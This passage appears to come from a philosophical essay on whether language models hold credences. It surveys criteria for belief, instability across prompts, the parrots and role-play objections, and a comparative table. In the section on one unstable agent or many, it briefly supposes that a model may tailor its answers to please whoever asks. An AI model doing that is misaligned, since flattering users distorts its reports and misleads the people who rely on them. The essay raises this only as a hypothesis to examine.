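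They don't extend these norms to changes of belief over time. Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should respond to evidence, but they think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. Editing a model's weights changes its beliefs from outside, much as a blow to the head might change a person's.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in the network's internal representations. They propose four criteria for when a representation is enough like a belief to be called one.

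- Accuracy: it should mostly be right on questions that researchers can settle and that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey the rules of logic or probability, and should not change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read it in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

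All four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements come in degrees. They don't set a minimum level of coherence, and they point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Other things being equal, the more coherent a representation is, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They also require the representation to cover combinations of claims. If a probe can read a network's confidence that Paris is in France and its confidence that Proust was French, it should also be able to read its confidence in "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

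One reason to require coherence is that a believer should have roughly one view of the world. If a network strongly represented "seven is larger than two" as true but not "two is smaller than seven", it would be hard to say what it believed.

Uniformity is the least secure of the four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model without it might still track the truth piecemeal. They include it mainly because a representation that differed from subject to subject would be of little use to researchers, so failing it is weaker evidence against belief than failing the others. They cite some evidence that models can fail it, since the activation pattern that marks truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

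These criteria support a weak version of premise 1, on which less coherence makes the case for attributing credences weaker. But they apply to an internal representation, whereas premise 2 is about answers. Dies and colleagues found small departures from coherence in most of the internal readings they examined, so a model could do reasonably well on the coherence criterion even if its answers were less coherent.

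### One unstable agent or many agents

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs must both represent the world and combine with desires to produce action. They find the evidence that language models meet the second condition suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, break a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. This makes it natural to say that an agent believes a test will pass or wants to fix a bug. But the user sets the agent's goals, and many agents start each session without memory of the last.

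Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. If a slight change in a prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. They suggest two possible replies.

One view is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Gemini's two answers about a blockade in the experiments on linked questions would then come from two agents that disagree, and neither agent need be incoherent. To test whether a single agent is coherent, researchers would have to ask both questions in one chat, where Filbry and colleagues found far fewer violations. But all these agents have the same weights, so if their average answers are still incoherent, something they share must be responsible.

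The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different people different answers to achieve it. Its answers would then be poor evidence of its beliefs. This reply could explain why a model agrees with whoever is asking, but not why it answers 70% and then 80% when the same person repeats a question word for word.

### Prediction and role play

Some sceptics think the whole search for credences is misguided. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the "stochastic parrots" argument of Emily Bender and colleagues, that language models only reproduce patterns in text without understanding it. On this view, we should expect fluent contradictions. Murray Shanahan similarly argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences.

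Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen the islands. They argue that when one islander describes a new invention, a catapult, the octopus can't understand what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent. They point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

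One reply to the parrots argument is that a system that predicts text can also represent the world, since knowing some physics helps it predict a physics textbook. The Othello network supports this reply, because researchers trained it only to predict moves, yet found the state of the board in its activations. But this result doesn't show that a chatbot has graded beliefs about, say, the future of a textile plant.

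The idea that language models play roles is harder to dismiss. An actor playing a doctor may say "I'm 90% sure it's strep" without having any view about the patient. Similarly, a chatbot's stated probability may belong to the helpful character it portrays, which could explain why different prompts can produce different opinions. Unlike the actor, however, the model may have no views of its own.

Wilder leaves open whether the character or the network behind it has the beliefs. If the character has them, inconsistencies between characters give no reason to doubt that each has coherent credences. But if one agent underlies all the characters, the same inconsistencies might show that its beliefs are incoherent, or that it has none.

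### The verdicts compared

The argument from inconsistency depends on premise 1 (about what credences require), premise 2 (about models' answers), and an unstated assumption that the answers reflect the credences. In the table, "yes" means that a model could have credences despite the inconsistency, provided it meets the theory's other conditions.

| What a credence is | Answers to one question vary | Answers to linked questions stay incoherent | Reports steadily disagree with choices | What a defender can reject |
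|---|---|---|---|---|
| A propensity to sample | Yes | Yes, if the method of answering is at fault | Only if the propensity guides the choices | The unstated step |
| What represents coherent preferences | Yes, if choices are stable | Yes, if choices are coherent | Yes, because choices fix the credence | The unstated step |
| What best makes sense of behaviour | Yes, if the variation is limited or each chat is a separate agent | Only if the errors are mild or understandable | Only if some goal explains the difference | Premise 2, if the errors are small or lie between separate agents |
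| A mental state that causes behaviour | Yes | Yes, unless the state's role includes coherence | Yes, if the state causes the choices | Premise 1 or the unstated step |
| Something basic and undefinable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Premise 1 |
| A belief about probability | Yes, if beliefs change or reports are noisy | Yes, as contradictory beliefs | Doubtful, unless the reports are insincere | Premise 1 |
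| The share of agreement in a model's replies (Minimal Assent Connection) | Yes, for one fixed wording | Yes, as incoherent credences | Yes, unless the model is lying | Premise 1 |
| An internal representation that meets the four criteria | Yes, if the representation is stable | Yes, if the representation is fairly coherent | Only if the representation still shapes output | The unstated step |
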